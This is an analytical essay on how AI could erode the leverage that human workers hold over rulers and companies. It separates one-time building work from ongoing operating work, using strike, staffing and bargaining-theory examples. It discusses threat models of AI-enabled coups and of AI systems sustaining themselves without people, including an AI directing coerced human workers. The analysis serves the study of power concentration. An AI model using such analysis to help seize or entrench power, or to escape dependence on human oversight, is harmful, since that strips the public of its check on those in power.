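# One-time and ongoing human dependencies in building an automated power base

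## Why people in power need other people's work

An automated power base is a stock of machines, chips, energy supply and weapons that lets a few people produce what they want and coerce everyone else with little human help. Nobody has one yet. A ruler, company or small group that wanted one would need other people to build it and to keep it running. The need for builders is a one-time dependency that ends when construction ends, while the need for operators is an ongoing dependency that lasts as long as the power base is in use. The difference matters because people who do necessary work can refuse to do it, and the possibility that they will refuse has always put some limit on what the powerful can do. AI may remove that limit, and how much of it disappears, and how soon, depends partly on which kind of work people are still doing.

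### Rulers depend on people who can refuse

No dictator collects taxes in person. Officials assess and gather them, police deal with those who won't pay, and farmers, drivers and engineers keep the officials and the police fed and supplied. Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who studied nonviolent resistance, built a theory of power on this fact. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, argued that rulers have no power of their own and draw all of it from the society they govern. The theory names six sources:

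- authority, meaning that people accept the ruler's right to command
- the number of people who obey and help
- the skills those people have
- intangible things such as habits of obedience or a shared ideology
- material resources, including money and transport
- sanctions, meaning the punishments a ruler can inflict

Every item on the list depends on other people, including the last. A ruler can punish those who refuse, but only with the help of police and soldiers who still obey. Punishment also has to frighten its targets enough to make them go back to work, and sometimes it doesn't. Sharp also concluded that the more closely a ruler controls a society, the more helpers the ruler needs. For example, a government that wants to read everyone's letters has to employ many readers.

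Even so, many hated rulers have stayed in power for decades. Sharp's explanation was that refusal threatens a ruler only when many people refuse at the same time and keep it up under repression, which they can rarely do without organisations of their own, such as unions, churches, parties or town governments. Where a ruler has broken those organisations, the police can deal with objectors one by one. The online essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* gives two cases that fit. Medieval peasants grew all the food, which should have given them power over their rulers, but they were poor, illiterate and scattered. Soviet citizens were literate and lived in an industrial economy, but the state watched and censored every channel they might have used to organise.

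Dependence on people's work also shapes how states behave when nobody is refusing to do it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the spread of public schooling and political rights to states' need for educated workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. It notes that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. Rentier states, which live on outside income such as oil revenue, provide a contrast because they need their citizens' taxes less and can listen to them less. This comparison illustrates the point more than it tests it, since oil states differ from other states in many ways, and even a very rich one still needs guards and clerks. But it suggests that the less a state depends on its citizens, the less accountable it is to them.

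Large undertakings need people too. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Rose Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million people to operate. She uses both figures to show how many people a big undertaking has to persuade that its aims are at least acceptable. The examples also illustrate the difference between one-time and ongoing needs, since the Manhattan Project needed people to create something new, while Amazon needs them to keep running.

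### What leverage consists of

Leverage is the ability to win concessions by threatening to withhold something the other side needs. The sociologist Richard Emerson worked out most of its logic in the early 1960s. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling a person "powerful" as one might call a person tall. Power, on this account, belongs to a relation between two parties, and it equals the other party's dependence:

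*power of A over B = dependence of B on A*

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A provides and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere, taking into account what B would have to give up to do so. Emerson treated power as a potential that may never become visible. Workers at a plant that has not had a strike in thirty years may still have a great deal of leverage, and the managers may have been quietly accommodating them the whole time.

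Leverage therefore depends partly on how much a refusal harms the other side and how easily that side can replace the people refusing. In research on organisations, *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) similarly ties a department's power to how central it is, how hard it is to replace, and how well it copes with uncertainty for the others.

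Emerson's two variables leave out time, and with machines time matters a great deal. A farm without workers at harvest loses the crop within weeks. A dam without engineers may go on producing electricity for much longer. The grace period is the time for which a system keeps working after the people it needs stop work. Suppose that a stoppage costs *c* per day once the system fails, that replacing the refusers takes *R* days, and that the grace period is *G* days. Then, roughly,

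*total loss = c × (R − G)*, or nothing at all if *G* is longer than *R*.

If a water plant can run for three days without its crew and new staff need ninety days of training, a walkout leaves the town without clean water for eighty-seven days. If the plant can run unattended for four months, the same walkout doesn't interrupt the supply, although the water is just as vital and the crew just as skilled. This calculation is crude, because real losses tend to grow as a stoppage drags on and replacements arrive a few at a time. But it shows that people can do indispensable work and still have very little leverage if whoever depends on them has time to replace them.

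The last factor is whether the people refusing can act together. If one technician in a crew of forty quits, the other thirty-nine cover the shifts. In Emerson's terms, a coalition works by removing the other side's alternatives. An employer can replace any one worker with another until all of them agree to refuse together. The sociologist Beverly Silver, building on Erik Olin Wright, makes the same distinction between "associational" power, which workers get from organising, and "structural" power, which they get from scarce skills or their place in the economy (the political group Revolutionary Socialism in the 21st Century has a short summary). Strikers lose wages and sometimes go to jail, so a group that could do enormous damage by stopping work may never dare to do it.

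A very low value on any one of these parts can cancel the rest, as the peasants found.

### The claim that AI ends the dependence

In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the research organisation Forethought, that AI could remove this whole structure. Roughly, they reason that today even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, which spreads power through society whether or not the constitution does. Sufficiently advanced AI could do all of those jobs. Leaders would have reasons to let it, since competitors would be doing the same and machines could be more reliably loyal than human staff. Once the replacement is complete, no one in the chain of command is left to refuse, and a general strike fails because the AI workers carry on. In terms of the formula above, replacement time drops to almost zero,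 so the loss from a refusal does too, however large or well organised the crowd is.

The argument assumes an AI that outperforms top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power and controls robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought said this was far beyond the systems of early 2025. It cited a rough estimate that a humanoid robot then cost about $18 an hour to run and that mass production might bring this below $1, but cautioned that robots still needed significant technical progress to match people at every task.

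Hadshar's profile extends the point from coups to ordinary economic life. If machines do all the economic and military work, people have no valuable labour to withhold and no force to use, so strikes and uprisings become less effective. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar called labour a "nonseizable, valuable good". A government can imprison workers and confiscate almost everything they own, but it can't take their ability to work and use it without them. She also said that the need for labour limits how extreme the projects of the rich can be, because anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run a company the size of Amazon has to find very large numbers of willing people. With AI, money buys labour directly, because more computing power means more copies, and the copies do not need to be persuaded.

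Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming a plot. In their account, firms and governments replace people for ordinary reasons of cost and competition. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so at present the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. If that labour were replaced, wages would disappear, then much of the spending, and institutions would lose much of their reason to look after the public.

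The weakest part of this argument is probably its assumption that AI systems will obey. Forethought concedes that they will not be slavishly loyal to leaders by default, because many people will press for systems that follow the law. An AI system that refuses unlawful orders would preserve some of the check that people provide when they refuse them. But that check would then depend on whoever trains the system, and a ruler may find a few engineers easier to pressure than a million soldiers.

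Another objection is that people with no labour to withhold already have influence. Pensioners, for example, can't strike, but politicians court them anyway. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* attributes this to the people who hold the jobs and the guns preferring order to chaos. That seems right, but it means that pensioners' influence depends on other people's leverage. People disagree about whether laws and habits would still protect everyone once machines held both the jobs and the guns, and there is no historical case to settle the question.

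### Partial automation in late 2026

These arguments are clearest when machines do everything, and the world of late 2026 is a long way from that. AI systems now do a large share of the programming at the companies that develop them, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Automation of physical work is far behind. People still dig the foundations of data centres, wire the buildings, mine the copper, drive the trucks, repair the turbines and replace the parts that fail. An AI system can write the control software for a power station, but machines can't yet do every repair there.

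The time needed to replace many programmers is falling fast, but the time needed to replace the people who maintain the grid has hardly changed. Every piece of software work that shifts to AI also makes the economy depend slightly more on the electricity and hardware those people supply. Some leverage may therefore be moving toward physical workers, even as the total shrinks. France gives a rough idea of what a minority can do. Services make up about 80% of its economy, but *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* observes that the remaining fifth can still paralyse the country by striking. On this view, office workers have been benefiting from dockworkers' ability to close the port. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* acknowledges that this idea is hard to falsify, because it predicts that nothing much will happen to democracies until machines take over the last of the material work, and that a great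 deal could then happen at once.

Wages might follow a similar path. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, the share of tasks that machines can't do falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete. A note in the 80,000 Hours profile also allows for an early rise. If tasks that only humans can do become the bottleneck on growth, they could become very valuable, though perhaps not for long. Neither source predicts when this would happen.

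High pay also doesn't guarantee leverage. If AI takes over farming, manufacturing and transport, people may still find good jobs as therapists, live performers or personal chefs, where customers are paying for a human being. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* says that nothing would happen if every podcaster in the world went on strike. So even in a future with full employment, very few people might be able to stop anything important by refusing to work.

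For now, the people who build, repair and supply the machines are among those who can stop a would-be ruler by refusing to work. Someone trying to build an automated power base needs all of them today, but may not need all of them once it is built. The question is which of these needs would remain.

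## What is needed once and what is needed all the time

One-time dependencies cover construction, installation and stockpiling, while ongoing ones last as long as the system is in use. Both terms describe how a kind of work relates to a particular system, so the same person can meet both kinds of need. An electrician meets a one-time need when she wires a new data centre and an ongoing one when she repairs cooling pumps in the finished building next door. Job titles therefore don't reliably show which kind of need a person meets.

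### The test and the grace period

The test is to ask what would fail, and how soon, if everyone who does a certain kind of work stopped for good tomorrow. It assumes that everyone else keeps working and that nobody trains replacements. The time until failure is the grace period, which ends when the system's output drops below what its owner needs.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate between Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, over when AI systems could keep themselves going without people. Cotra wanted someone to track the answer to this question: "How many humans could drop dead today without affecting the AIs?" Taken literally, the question doesn't specify how soon the effects would have to appear. If every chip factory worker vanished, the chips in today's data centres would keep working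 at first, but some years later their owners would be short of replacements.

The distinction between one-time and ongoing needs is partly one of degree. A need would be strictly one-time only if the grace period never ended, and nothing people build lasts forever. In practice, a need counts as one-time if its grace period, *G*, is longer than the number of years the owner cares about, *T*. The people who pour a building's foundations are a one-time need for a ruler planning for twenty years, but a ruler planning for a dynasty would eventually need others to replace the foundations.

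This comparison shows only whether the need comes back. As with the water plant, how much a refusal hurts the owner still depends on how fast the owner can find replacements. For anyone planning two decades ahead, a need that returns every eight years is ongoing, but if the owner can train a new crew in two years, the people who meet that need have little leverage.

Owners can also lengthen a grace period by stockpiling. Micron, an American memory chip maker, plans four factories in Clay, New York. According to NIST's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement*, a US government review of the plan, Micron would lease a warehouse within twenty miles of the site to store raw silicon wafers, spare robots and electronics, and components for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. With these stocks, the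 plant could do without some of its suppliers for a while, but someone would still have to install the parts.

### Six hard cases

Concrete work is about as close to a purely one-time need as any in the industry. If all the concrete workers stopped, a finished data centre would stand for decades, but work on a half-built one would stall within days.

Chip designers are harder to classify. A finished design is a set of files, and a factory can make a million chips from those files without talking to the designer again. Without designers, chips already in use would keep running, but there would be no next generation. A ruler who already had enough computing power might not care, but a company whose rivals were about to bring out faster chips would care a great deal. Whether designers are needed once or all the time therefore depends on whether the owner needs the system to keep doing what it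 does or to keep up with rivals.

When technicians stop replacing failed servers, a large data centre loses capacity gradually, because software can move work from failed machines to working ones. If, for illustration, 4% of the servers fail each year and the owner can spare 10% of them, the grace period before the loss matters is two and a half years. The same building also needs people to look after power and cooling, where a serious fault could shut down a whole hall the same day. Workers in the same building can therefore have very different grace periods.

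Chip plants buy their most complicated machines from specialist firms, whose engineers help to install, adjust and repair them but may never appear on the plant's payroll. Installation is a one-time need and repair an ongoing one, though the same engineer often does both. If these engineers all stopped working, production would continue until a machine broke down in a way the plant's own staff couldn't fix, then shrink as more machines failed.

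Grid operators have one of the shortest grace periods. They keep electricity supply equal to demand. Software makes the fastest adjustments, but people in control rooms deal with failed power lines and unexpected shutdowns. A grid might run for hours without them on a calm day, but it might fail within an hour in a storm. An owner can avoid depending on them by generating power on site. Oracle (2025) describes such a plan in a fact sheet on Stargate, a $500 billion programme of AI data centres that it is building with OpenAI. The campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is to have gas turbines that run independently of the local grid. The owner would then depend on turbine crews and the people who keep the gas flowing, rather than on grid operators.

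The last case is an engineer whose undocumented know-how matters only when something breaks. Here the grace period is a matter of luck. Suppose that a fault only this engineer can fix turns up at random, once every two years on average. The chance that the plant gets through *t* years without one is then

*P(no such fault by time t) = e^(−t/2)*

which comes to about 78% for six months, 61% for one year and 8% for five years. If the plant has fifty machines and each one has such a fault at that rate, the first will come after about two weeks on average. On nearly every day of the year, an engineer like this looks dispensable. A manager who watched one machine for a month to find out who was needed would probably get it wrong.

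Lee made a similar point by imagining that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. Lee thought it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem. That figure is a guess that nobody can test. Cotra replied that AI companies would have a profit motive to train systems on this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. If that is right, an owner would need the engineers only until they had passed on what they know, so an ongoing dependency would become a one-time one.

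### Construction, replacement, expansion and operation

Building and running a site involves at least four kinds of work, and Microsoft's data centre site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, includes all four. Microsoft (2026) announced in June that the first data centre there was fully operational. Putting it up was first construction. Nearly 550 full-time staff now work there, mostly on daily operation. When they swap out a broken component, that is replacement. Crews next door are laying foundations and raising steel for another building, which Microsoft expects to finish in 2028. This work is expansion.

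The consequences of a refusal differ for each:

- If first construction stops, nothing that already exists fails, but the owner never gets the plant.
- If expansion stops, the owner keeps everything it has and can't get more.
- If replacement stops, capacity shrinks at the rate at which parts wear out.
- If daily operation stops, output falls within minutes, days or weeks, depending on how much the system can do unattended.

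Replacement causes most of the confusion because it uses builders' skills and can look just like construction, but it is an ongoing need. If computer chips have to be replaced every few years, then chip factories are part of the upkeep of every data centre, and a factory technician in Taiwan is helping to maintain a building in Wisconsin. Whether chip-making counts as a one-time or an ongoing need therefore depends on where one draws the boundary. If the boundary is a single data centre, the factory's work is finished when the chips arrive, but an automated power base as a whole needs that work for as long as its chips wear out.

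Whether expansion counts as a need depends on the owner's aims. A ruler who only wants to hold on to power could stop expanding and would then no longer need builders. A company in a race can't easily stop. It needs each building built only once, but it may need builders for as long as the race lasts, so a concrete worker who finishes at Mount Pleasant can move to the next site.

Micron's plan shows how the line between one-time and ongoing needs can blur over time. The NIST review describes four fabs built one after another, with interior work on each overlapping the start of the next, so that construction would be continuous from 2025 to 2041. *Micron Technology Delays Megafab Construction in Clay, NY* (ConstructConnect, 2025) reported that the final version of the review, released in November 2025, moved the opening of the first two fabs back by two to three years. Even after the last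 fab reaches full production, about 300 construction workers would stay on to refit the plant for each new generation of memory chip. Without them the factory could keep making older chips, so whether they meet an ongoing need depends on whether anyone still wants those chips.

### Builders and permanent staff at five sites

Companies and governments publish job numbers for large projects, usually to win permits, subsidies or goodwill. Comparing the peak number of builders on site with the permanent staff afterwards gives a rough measure of how much human labor a project needs once and how much it needs all the time.

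For data centres, the peak at Mount Pleasant comes from Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin*. The peak at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, comes from *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (Souders, 2026), by Oracle executive Matt Souders. Figures for Hyperion, the AI campus that Meta is building in Louisiana, come from *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, an announcement by the state agency Louisiana Economic Development.

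The government review gives Micron's numbers for chip plants. The other example is the Arizona site of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Construction Briefing's *Taiwanese chip firm sends more workers to speed up construction* reported how many people were on site each day before the first plant opened, and TSMC gives the expected staff of the first three plants.

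| Site | Builders at peak | Permanent staff | Builders per permanent worker | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin (data centre) | more than 3,000 | nearly 550 | 5.5 | Microsoft |
| Abilene, Texas (data centre) | up to 9,000 | nearly 1,700 planned, including a nearby expansion | 5.3 | Souders; Oracle |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (data centre) | 7,500 planned | about 1,000 planned | 7.5 | Louisiana Economic Development |
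| TSMC, Arizona (chip plants) | 12,000 on site daily | 6,000 planned | 2.0 | Construction Briefing; TSMC |
| Micron, New York (chip plants) | about 4,200 planned | 9,005 planned | 0.5 | NIST |

The data centres have five to eight builders for every permanent worker. The chip plants have two or fewer, and Micron's would employ about twice as many people in operation as at the peak of construction. One reason is that a chip plant needs many staff at all hours. Each Micron fab would have at least 2,000 manufacturing employees, most of them working overlapping 11.5-hour shifts that cover the whole week. A data centre mainly needs people to keep the equipment powered, cooled, repaired and guarded. Meta's *One Year In* (2025) lists electricians, cooling specialists, server and network technicians, security staff and engineers.

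Another reason is scheduling, which makes the chip plant ratios less informative than they look. Micron's construction workforce peaks for roughly six months per fab, and the four fabs are years apart. If the company built all four at once, the peak could reach 16,800 workers and the ratio would rise from 0.5 to about 1.9, even though the plant and the total amount of work would be the same.

The ratios also depend heavily on who is counted. Microsoft says nearly 10,000 construction workers contributed at Mount Pleasant over two years, which gives 18 per permanent worker instead of 5.5. NIST's *TSMC Arizona*, the government's page on the subsidy, lists more than 20,000 construction jobs in all, which raises TSMC's ratio from 2.0 to 3.3. Comparing the 12,000 people on site with the 3,000 whom the first plant employed, a staff figure from Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025), gives a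 ratio of 4. Hyperion's ratio has changed with its size. Before the expansion, Meta was planning for 5,000 builders and a little over 500 operating jobs, or about 10 to 1.

Abilene is the most extreme case. Construction Owners' *Stargate AI Data Center Nears Completion in Abilene* gives about 300 permanent jobs there against roughly 6,000 builders, a ratio of 20 to 1. Oracle's figure of 1,700 permanent jobs is probably higher in part because it includes the expansion nearby. Builders had put in nearly 20 million hours at Abilene by June 2026. At 2,000 hours a year each, a staff of 1,700 would match that in about six years, and a staff of 300 in about 33. So it isn't clear whether building this data centre takes more human work than running it.

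Most of these numbers are also forecasts from organisations with a reason to make them large. *Where the CHIPS Fall*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared actual employment in the Arizona county where TSMC built with an estimate of what it would have been without the investment. After construction began in 2021, the sectors involved had roughly 11,500 to 16,400 more jobs on average. Construction gained the most, followed by equipment suppliers and engineering services. Chip manufacturing showed no measurable net change, because existing plants cut staff while the new ones hired. The new plants do have operators, but many of the people who depend on the plants, and on whom the plants depend, work for other firms.

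### Why a headcount does not measure leverage

Bargaining power depends on how much disruption a refusal to work would cause, and the number of people refusing has only a small effect on that. The table therefore does not show that builders have the most power at data centres or that operators have the most at chip plants.

A hypothetical plant has 400 guards and general technicians and six engineers who understand its most difficult machines. If either group refused to work, production would stop after two weeks. The owner could replace the 400 in a month, so their refusal would stop production for 16 days. Training new engineers would take two years, so the engineers' refusal would stop it for 716 days. By this measure, the engineers have about 45 times as much leverage, although they are about 1.5% of the staff. If they wrote manuals good enough to cut the training time to three weeks,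 their refusal would stop production for seven days, less time than the larger group's would.

While 12,000 people were working at TSMC's Arizona site every day, the company sent additional specialists from Taiwan for a limited time, saying it was handling its most advanced equipment and needed "skilled expertise", Construction Briefing reported. TSMC didn't disclose how many it sent. They would barely show up in a count of jobs at the site, but a shortage of them could evidently hold up the whole plant.

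Headcounts can both overstate and understate how many people production depends on. Micron's 9,005 employees include business and administrative staff, and some of their work could stop for months before production suffered. The count excludes the tool maker's service engineers, the grid operators and the gas pipeline crews. Lee gave other examples of workers who are easily overlooked, such as miners, loggers, and people who climb poles or squeeze into crawl spaces to connect cables. A robot might do 99% of such a task and still need a person on site, at a particular mine in Chile for example, to do the remaining 1%. That person would work few hours, but the mine might stop without them.

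The total number of necessary people matters in one way, because a small group is easier to pay off or imprison than a large one. Cotra argued that once AI systems needed only thousands or hundreds of people, a handful of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough to sustain them. She guessed that the number today is in the tens of millions, and Lee agreed. Neither had counted, and Cotra wanted somebody to map the whole production chain and track the number as it shrinks.

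The kind of person needed matters as much as the number. Cotra described an AI population that relied on a thousand unskilled workers who wore cameras and earpieces and followed the AI's instructions. Lee thought such an arrangement would take tens of millions of people, but agreed that it could come a decade or more before robots could do everything. The AI would depend on those workers every day. But since the AI would supply all the knowledge, almost anyone could replace a worker, and no worker could gain much by refusing alone.

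## Why builders may lose their leverage when the work is done

An electrician wiring a data centre can delay its opening by walking off the job, but once the building is running she has nothing left to withhold from its owner. If that is true of builders in general, a ruler or company could put up with their demands for a few years and then ignore them. The argument has four premises:

1. Builders have leverage because the owner would lose something if they refused to work.
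2. The owner would lose something only until the work is complete.
3. The owner won't need the builders for a later round of work.
4. Nothing else, such as a law or a share of ownership, protects what the builders won.

If the first three claims are true, builders lose their leverage when the work ends. The fourth claim is that they also lose their gains, which doesn't follow from the loss of leverage alone. A builder who is paid every Friday still has that money after the plant opens. But she could lose whatever the owner promised to provide later, such as a pension, a share of the profits or a say in how the owner uses the plant.

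### Eight days without concrete

The premise that a refusal is costly had a good test in June 2026, when the drivers who deliver ready-mixed concrete around Seoul stopped work. Their area included two of South Korea's biggest chip projects, Samsung Electronics' at Pyeongtaek and SK Hynix's at Yongin. The drivers own their trucks and earned 75,800 won (about $55) per trip before fuel. Their union demanded 8,000 won more and the concrete makers offered 2,500, according to Bizhankook's *Ready-Mix Concrete Union Approves Seoul Metropolitan Area Transport Fee Agreement*. A union official said that a construction slump had cut their work from as many as 80 trips a month to fewer than half that, leaving drivers with less than the minimum wage after costs. Lee and Yang's Reuters article *South Korea concrete delivery halt threatens Samsung, SK Hynix chip plant work* gives the union's estimate that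 around 8,000 members would take part.

The concrete truck drivers had most of the advantages that make a refusal to work damaging. Concrete has to be poured before it hardens, so nobody can stockpile it. The concrete makers sent out their own trucks, leased others and called on drivers from a rival union, but more than 90% of the drivers around the two sites belonged to the striking union. Asia Business Daily's *Both SK hynix and Samsung Halted... Crisis Hits Semiconductor Factories* cites an industry official who said supply had fallen below 10% of normal.

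On the second day, with a government ministry mediating, the two sides agreed on a rise of 4,200 won, or 5.5%. Union members rejected it, with 68.3% voting against. *Ready-mix concrete strike halts construction at Samsung, SK Hynix semiconductor sites* (Hong, 2026) reports that the next morning, union members blocked two concrete plants that were about to supply Samsung, which abandoned that day's pour. Pouring had also stopped at Yongin. By 12 June the strike had delayed about 160,000 cubic metres of concrete at 117 sites.

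SK Hynix nevertheless said it expected the short-term impact to be limited because it had changed the order of its construction work. Contractors on both projects had poured extra concrete in advance and were working on other jobs. Hong estimated that delays would become serious after about a week. A company in a dispute has reason to sound calm, so the statement alone is weak evidence, but it is consistent with what the contractors were doing. Concrete can't be stockpiled, but the foundations already finished gave both sites a short grace period.

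The strike ended on 15 June, too soon to show what a month without concrete would have done. The final deal kept the rise at 4,200 won but ran for eight months instead of a year. The concrete makers had refused to add even 100 won to their earlier offer, so the union asked for a shorter contract. The makers also agreed to keep negotiating fees for the whole region at once. According to *Ready-mix concrete strike called off as union ratifies tentative deal* (Boo, 2026), 65.9% of voters approved the deal. Boo thought growing public criticism had helped push it through. The drivers lost about a week's income and got roughly half the money they had asked for, plus the right to ask again four months sooner.

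Drivers in the same region had done much better four years earlier. In July 2022 they stopped work for three days and won a 24.5% rise in fees over two years, according to Kim's *Ready-mix Concrete Transport Union Reaches Transport Fee Agreement*. Concrete hardened just as quickly then. The clearest difference is demand, since shipments in 2025 were the lowest since 1999. The starting fee was also lower in 2022, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that builders' leverage varies with how much their customers want to build. Drivers asked for far more where customers were in a hurry. At Samsung's site they reportedly wanted 1.5 million won for four trips on a Saturday, according to Herald Business' *Mixer trucks in Greater Seoul set to stop operations June 8*, or 375,000 won a trip, about five times the ordinary fee.

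A costly refusal also gives the owner a reason to find a way around the people who refuse. Very large projects normally mix concrete on site, which cuts the need for delivery trucks. An industry official told Herald Business that the drivers' opposition had blocked most on-site concrete plants at Pyeongtaek and Yongin. The newspaper also reported that Samsung's construction arm had dropped a plan for such plants after the drivers objected. During the strike, the construction association asked the government to make the plants easier to install. According to Jeon's *8,000 Won vs. 2,500 Won* (2026), the ministry said it was considering this for semiconductor sites. If the ministry does this, the drivers could lose much of their leverage over chip factories while the factories are still half built.

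So the premise that refusal is costly holds up, though the drivers who refused to work for eight days, 70% of the region's total by Jeon's figure, won only a modest raise.

### How sudden the loss is

The strike affected only buildings that didn't exist yet. Samsung and SK Hynix didn't need concrete to keep making chips in their finished plants. This is what the premise about completion predicts, and a simple calculation shows how abruptly builders can lose their leverage.

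Suppose that a plant costs $10 billion, that the owner spends the money evenly over 1,000 days, and that the finished plant will earn $5 million a day. Interest on the money already spent runs at 0.02% a day, or about 7% a year. If a crew that everyone else is waiting for stops work for a day, the plant opens a day late, and the owner loses a day's earnings plus a day's interest:

- On day 100, the loss is $5 million plus $0.2 million in interest.
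- On day 990, it is $5 million plus almost $2 million.
- On day 1,001, it is nothing.

On these assumptions, builders' leverage peaks just before the plant opens, then disappears. Real projects are messier, because some jobs can wait while others can't, and plants open in stages. But the owner's position still worsens as more money goes into the unfinished plant, until it opens.

Most builders are gone before the last days of a project, because each trade finishes at a different time. The concrete crews may leave a chip plant a year or more before the technicians who install and adjust its machines, and they lose their leverage over that plant when they go. This makes it hard for builders to act together. By the time the installers are in the strongest position, the concrete crews are working for someone else and can help only if they are willing to strike at their new site.

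Installers who stay on as repair staff or who know an undocumented fix are still needed after the work is done. They have become operators, though, so their position gives no leverage to the installers who leave.

The premise that no later round needs the builders is much weaker, at least for now. The Seoul drivers finish each building within months, but they keep their leverage because there is always another building. Herald Business lists disputes or stoppages by concrete drivers somewhere in South Korea in 2019, 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2025. The shorter contract they accepted in June makes sense only if they expect their customers to need them again in March 2027. SK Hynix plans four chip plants at Yongin, so they are probably right. Data centre builders are in a similar position. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the largest American technology companies will spend some $670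 billion this year on computing clusters, about 2% of the country's GDP. As long as that spending continues, an owner who cheats the builders of one site has to deal with the same trades at the next.

Whether builders lose their leverage quickly therefore depends on both premises. Completion ends it suddenly at a particular site, but later rounds of building determine whether a whole trade loses it suddenly, gradually or not at all. If all owners stopped building in the same year, the trade would lose its leverage that year. If construction tapered off over fifteen years, the leverage would too, and builders would have time to notice and perhaps to bargain for something lasting.

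Whether builders have other protections affects how quickly they lose their gains, but not how quickly they lose their leverage. An owner can cancel a promised annual payment in a month, but would find it much harder to take back wages already in the bank.

Repeated building protects builders only while they expect another project, and the owner usually knows more than they do about whether there will be one. A company that has decided to stop after its current site has no reason to tell them. The builders would bargain as though their good relationship with the company still mattered, and would learn that it didn't after the work was finished.

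### The obsolescing bargain

The best-developed theory of this kind of lost leverage concerns companies rather than workers. Raymond Vernon's 1971 book *Sovereignty at Bay* introduced the obsolescing bargain, which describes what happens between a foreign company and the government of the country where it invests. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains the steps.

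At first, a mining company has the upper hand. It could open a copper mine in any of several countries, and it knows how to run one, which the host government doesn't, so the government offers generous terms. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't move it if the relationship goes bad. If the copper turns out to be more profitable than anyone expected, the government sees large sums leave the country every year. Meanwhile, local engineers and firms learn the business and begin to look like possible replacements. The government then raises taxes, adds conditions, or takes the mine. Vernon later attributed the question "What have you done for me lately?" to host governments, according to *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000).

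Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal (2015), in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, put the same conflict into a model. Let *R* be the total profit from the resource after the costs of extraction, and *P* the share of it that the company takes out of the country. Then

*host country's income = (1 − P) × R*

Before the mine exists, *R* depends on *P*, because a company that keeps more will invest more. In a made-up example, a company that keeps 30% might dig a mine that yields 100, leaving 70 for the country. At 40% it might dig a bigger one that yields 130, leaving 78. At 60% the mine might yield 150, but the country would get only 60, so a sensible government would offer 40%.

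Once the company has dug the mine, though, the yield is 130 whatever the company's share. The government can then cut that share to 10% and raise its own income from 78 to 117. Companies can foresee this, so such deals often include clauses that make the terms very hard to change. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal add that the share a government is willing to give up shrinks as the country develops, because it has less need of the company's skills, so even a government that kept its word for years would come to regard the old terms as too generous.

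Much the same argument applies to builders as to the mining company. Builders' share of the gains is high while the owner still needs to attract their work, but the owner has less reason to honour it once the plant's output no longer depends on them. But the company owns the mine and expects decades of profit from it, while most builders are paid as they work and have less for anyone to seize. Mining companies were also usually operators as well as builders, so a government that threw them out often lost the people who kept the mine going.

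That second difference probably explains why some of these takeovers didn't last. A book review published by CAIA, an association of investment professionals, describes a cycle in the oil industry. States seize the companies' assets, eventually find that they still need the companies, and invite them back on terms that favour the companies. Once the companies have repaired and expanded the facilities, their leverage weakens and a new generation of nationalists starts to plan the next takeover.

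### Where the pattern failed

The theory held up well in the industries Vernon had in mind. Governments in developing countries nationalised many foreign mines and oil operations in the early 1970s. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, described the evidence from extractive industries as strong. But when Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott got nearly full compensation, while its competitor Anaconda got none. Theodore Moran traced the difference to Kennecott's alliances inside and outside Chile, which Anaconda lacked. Both companies had sunk their capital and lost their leverage over the mines, so the case is a fairly clean counterexample to the premise that nothing else protects what a builder won.

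A Canadian case is relevant to the premise about later rounds. Eden and colleagues cite a 1986 study of the government's National Energy Program, which foreign oil companies defeated by moving their drilling rigs out of the country, cancelling new investment and getting the American government to take their side. The companies still had some leverage because Canada wanted new wells in addition to the ones it already had.

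Outside natural resources, the pattern was much weaker. Kobrin examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries and found that bargaining power did shape how governments treated them, but did not inherently shift to the government over time. Where technology kept changing and the subsidiary was part of a global production network, the company's position weakened very slowly and sometimes improved. In Mexico's car industry, power shifted in the opposite direction from Vernon's prediction. The government was strongest at the start, when foreign car makers wanted access to Mexican buyers, and the companies gained power as they built ties with local suppliers and dealers. Eden and colleagues reported that by 2004 most scholars of international business thought the theory was no longer useful. Eden's group disagreed and proposed keeping Vernon's account of bargaining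 but dropping the assumption that the company's power must decline.

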